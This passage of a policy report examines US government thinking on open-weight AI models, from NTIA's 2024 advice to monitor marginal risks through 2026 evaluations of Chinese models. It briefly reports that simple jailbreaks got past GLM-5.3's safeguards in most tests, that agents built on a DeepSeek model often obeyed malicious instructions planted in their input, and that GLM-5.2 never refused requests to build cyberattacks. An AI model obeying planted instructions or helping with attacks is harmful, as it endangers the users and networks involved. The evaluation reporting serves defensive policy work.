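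Meta's position was closer to these commenters' than its rhetoric suggests. It wrote that not every model should be open, and it had limited access to Audiobox, an audio model that people could use to impersonate someone's voice. They differed mainly over who should decide. Meta wanted to leave the choice to developers, with common standards, while the Center for AI Policy wanted prevention and the Johns Hopkins centre wanted the government to have controls ready.

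### Now that the best open models are Chinese

NTIA assumed that American open models were ahead when it described the geopolitical risks. The best open models are now Chinese, which changes how strong each objection is.

The objection about rival states is weaker, at least for China, because a Chinese military laboratory has little reason to build on an American open model when better ones are available at home. Withers suggested that the United States share models roughly level with China's and hold back its most advanced ones. That policy would now have a different effect, since American open models would have to improve considerably to match China's. The objection still applies to any future American release that is well ahead of the Chinese models. Limits on American weights would not stop other hostile states from using the Chinese models.

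The worries about criminals and about irreversibility are stronger. An attacker can download a capable model from a developer outside American jurisdiction, and the United States can neither prevent that model's release nor undo it. The Johns Hopkins centre asked about foreign alternatives. For most purposes they now exist, which is a strong argument against export controls on any American model that is no better than the Chinese ones. Their existence also makes OpenAI's advice to prepare society for misuse look better.

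Meta's prediction about a vacuum has come partly true, but not for the reason it gave. Chinese developers took the lead even though the United States never imposed the restrictions that Meta opposed. Imposing them now would probably widen that lead.

American officials explain China's progress differently, pointing to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying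 that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese development told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

If the official is even partly right, the case for closed models is more complicated, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through the API without obtaining the weights. The developer can look for suspicious customers, as OpenAI did with the hackers, but the accusations suggest such monitoring has missed a great deal.

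Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in response, and an industry campaign opposed them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the campaign that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to assess and reduce risks, as developers of closed ones should. Such a ban would aim to keep foreign weights out of the United States, whereas the 2024 debate was about keeping American weights from rivals. It might protect American users from tampered models, but it would do very little about attackers abroad, who could still download the same files.

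## Why did NTIA recommend monitoring instead of restrictions, and what became of the advice?

When NTIA gave its advice in July 2024, many of the leading open-weight models were American, so US restrictions would have had more effect then than now. NTIA still recommended against them, largely because of how it decided which risks to count.

### Which risks counted

NTIA counted a risk from open weights only if it met three conditions:

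- the risk is greater with open weights than with comparable closed models;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the weights that are already public.

Under NTIA's test, the risk that a new open model could write convincing phishing emails doesn't count if closed models write them just as well for anyone who asks. It also doesn't count if older open models can do the same, because criminals could still use those if the new model were blocked. NTIA judged benefits by the same test. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another one.

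The test requires evidence that is very hard to get in time. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so their results provide a baseline but can't measure what a future release will add. NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after" the models had been released, when a restriction would achieve little. Its partial solution was to watch the leading closed models, because any dangerous ability they gain will probably reach open models within months or years.

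### The three options

NTIA compared three policies:

| Option | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the release of weights | Could slow hostile states and make biological weapons harder to develop | Less safety research and outside scrutiny; talent may move abroad; foreign models remain available; possible free-speech problems |
| Monitor, and be ready to act | Keeps the benefits while officials build expertise; later action can target a specific risk | Costs the government a lot; burdens small companies; disclosures could expose trade secrets |
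| Accept or promote openness | Lightest regulation; helps small businesses and academics | Government learns less about the risks; dangerous models could reach anyone, from foreign states to amateurs |

Besides a ban, NTIA considered export controls, licences for companies that receive weights, and compulsory staged release. But it pointed out that the risks would persist despite any US restrictions if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. China's lead in open models has since made this probably the strongest of NTIA's arguments against restrictions.

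NTIA also argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to decide whether a ban was justified. This is a good reason not to restrict models whose dangers are uncertain, but it weakens as the possible harm grows. Vetted researchers could also do some of this research without a public release, and NTIA recommended giving independent researchers access to certain closed models.

Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, since some courts have protected open-source software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), for example, a federal appeals court held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear whether this reasoning covers weights, because people can't read them the way they read code. NTIA took no side and wrote that any restriction would need legal and constitutional analysis.

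### What NTIA recommended

NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were "currently appropriate" or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". It did not find that open models were safe, and it declined to say whether their risks outweighed their benefits overall. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) sounded more enthusiastic, describing its recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available.

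NTIA proposed monitoring in three steps: collecting evidence, evaluating it, and acting on it if necessary. To collect evidence, the government would fund research and encourage audits, or require them where it had the authority. The audits would also cover closed models, because what these can do now, open ones may soon do. For each risk, officials would choose an indicator to track, a threshold that should prompt them to consider acting, and a set of possible responses.

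To evaluate the evidence, the government would compare the indicators with the thresholds and track how far open models trailed closed ones. It would act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It might allow access to a model only through an API, require hosting sites to remove its weights, or leave the weights available and reduce the harm in other ways, such as better email filters against phishing. NTIA suggested that existing export law or a new act of Congress might provide the necessary powers, but did not examine this in detail.

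NTIA also wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, so its advice depended on agencies building that capacity.

An appendix shows how officials might respond to the risk that AI models let more people make a weapon. They track how much specialised education a person would still need and how easily that person could buy the materials. Suppose experts conclude that someone with a relevant master's degree could succeed, using materials from a specialist supplier whose sales no law restricts. Under NTIA's grid, the government should then consider restricting either certain classes of models or the materials. If the person would need a doctorate, the grid lists only controls on materials. If a master's degree is enough but the law already regulates the materials heavily, the grid's recommendation is to do nothing.

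NTIA meant the grid only as an illustration, but neither of the grid's indicators measures whether open weights add to the risk from closed models. The option of restricting models also covers both open and closed ones. An official who followed the grid could therefore restrict open weights because of a risk that NTIA's three-condition test would exclude.

### Why a size threshold ages

A regulator applying the executive order's definition literally could monitor one model and overlook another that did better on some benchmarks. Meta's Llama 2 70B was large enough to meet the definition. Less than six months after the order, Meta released Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet it but, as NTIA pointed out, beat Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

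Size is an even less reliable guide to what specialised models can do. NTIA noted that some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters, and that people could make deepfake videos on a personal computer. It recommended considering many other factors, including training data, computing power, the number of users and performance on particular tasks. Computing power has a similar weakness, since better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount. Testing what a model can do is slower and more expensive, but it is much closer to what policymakers need to know.

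### How much warning closed models give

NTIA's plan depended on what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability first appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. Restrictions work best during this period because a release can't be undone.

Commenters disagreed about how far open models lag behind closed ones. In an endnote, NTIA quotes estimates of about 1.5 years from the Center for AI Policy and six months to a year from Unlearn.AI, a company that applies AI to clinical trials. Stability AI, which develops open models, said Llama 2 70B took about eight months to rival OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Falcon-180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, took about ten to exceed it. Meta said there were too many variables to give a general estimate.

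The choice of closed model for comparison explains some of the disagreement. Stability AI measured how long open developers took to catch up with GPT-3.5, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and no open model had clearly matched it when the comment period ended a year later. The GPT-3.5 gap can seem reassuringly or alarmingly short, depending on the reader, but the most important gap was the one with GPT-4, and its full length could not be measured because it had not yet closed.

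The best general estimate for 2026 is about four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated this as the average lag since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other estimates are somewhat longer:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese open model released in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of about six months. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body.
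- For cyber abilities, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the best open model six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the questions may end up in the training data, so the longer figure is worth taking seriously.

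These estimates generally count from the date a developer announces or releases a closed model. Leading companies have stronger models they haven't released, so officials who could test those would get more warning.

Even so, the government would have little time to act. Most of these estimates are shorter than the nine months the executive order allowed for NTIA's consultation and report.

The events of 2026 support NTIA's view that closed models give warning, but they also show how little a government may be able to do with that warning. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and limited access to it. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) judged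 that the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 also had strong capabilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

GLM-5.3 plausibly meets all three of NTIA's conditions for counting a risk, although its abilities can also help defenders. Defenders could use the five months' warning to fix software. US restrictions on American developers could not have stopped the model's release.

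### Who got what they wanted

NTIA recommended most of what Meta had asked for. Developers could continue to decide whether to release their weights, although NTIA left open the possibility of compulsory audits. The Center for AI Policy wanted action to prevent high-risk weights from becoming widely available, but NTIA did not recommend it.

The advice was too permissive by MIRI's standard, which put the burden of proof on developers. NTIA instead wanted evidence of harm before the government restricted a release. More data would not easily settle this disagreement, because both could accept the same tests and still disagree about what to do when the results are unclear.

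California's legislature wanted to go further than monitoring. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models, including open ones, to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

### From monitoring to promotion

The Biden administration kept to NTIA's position in its last weeks. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but exempted any model whose weights were public and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption follows the same logic as NTIA's condition about future releases, since restricting a model does little good if anyone can download a better one.

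President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order later that month. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the export rule and not enforce it. Controls on chips and other parts of the supply chain are separate. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints".

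The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open weights, which earlier policy had only tolerated. It described open models as valuable for innovation and for American influence abroad, and left developers to decide whether to release weights. It proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. This resembles the third option in NTIA's 2024 comparison, but the plan kept some monitoring. It directed CAISI (called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025) to evaluate advanced AI systems for national security risks and to study Chinese models.

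### What the government's tests found

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the closest the government has come to the monitoring NTIA recommended. In September 2025, CAISI reported that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In 2026, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, so not all Chinese models share this weakness.

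GLM-5.2 was still considerably worse at hacking than the best American models. On a benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into attacks, it scored 21 per cent, against 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. But it never refused in ten tests where it was asked to develop attacks.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack.

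The two institutes published their first results on 23 July, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. NTIA had feared that this kind of evidence would not be available before a release, but even with it, neither government had a way to stop Moonshot.

### Policy in late 2026

The United States does not restrict the public release of American open weights. In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, urged policymakers to keep it that way. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including the difficulty of tracing modified copies, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers.

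The White House has so far treated open models more lightly than closed ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for government access to certain AI models before release. In August, officials showed companies a framework for voluntary testing. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specifies that the exemption is for models made by US companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

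*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites American media in reporting that the framework asks developers to submit closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, and that open models might face review later if there were a breakthrough in their abilities. Testing closed models first is consistent with NTIA's advice, because they are usually ahead of open ones. The exemption would be much harder to defend if an American open model took the lead.

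Support for open models also has limits. The White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 critical technologies for national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The following month, Hedlin (2026) argued in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that Washington should make safer American open models a national priority, and that the question had received surprisingly little attention.

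No agency appears to have published the set of indicators, thresholds and responses that NTIA recommended. CAISI's benchmark scores could serve as indicators, and its comparisons with older American models measure how long open models take to catch up, but its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't specify a score at which the government should act. The August framework links an ability to a response, but only for closed models, and the response is a voluntary test. Agencies may have stricter thresholds in classified documents, which outsiders can't check.

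Congress has started to ask for some of the same information. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They found that American companies already used these models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. Their recommendations begin with building an American alternative, and the next section is titled "Know What Is Running".
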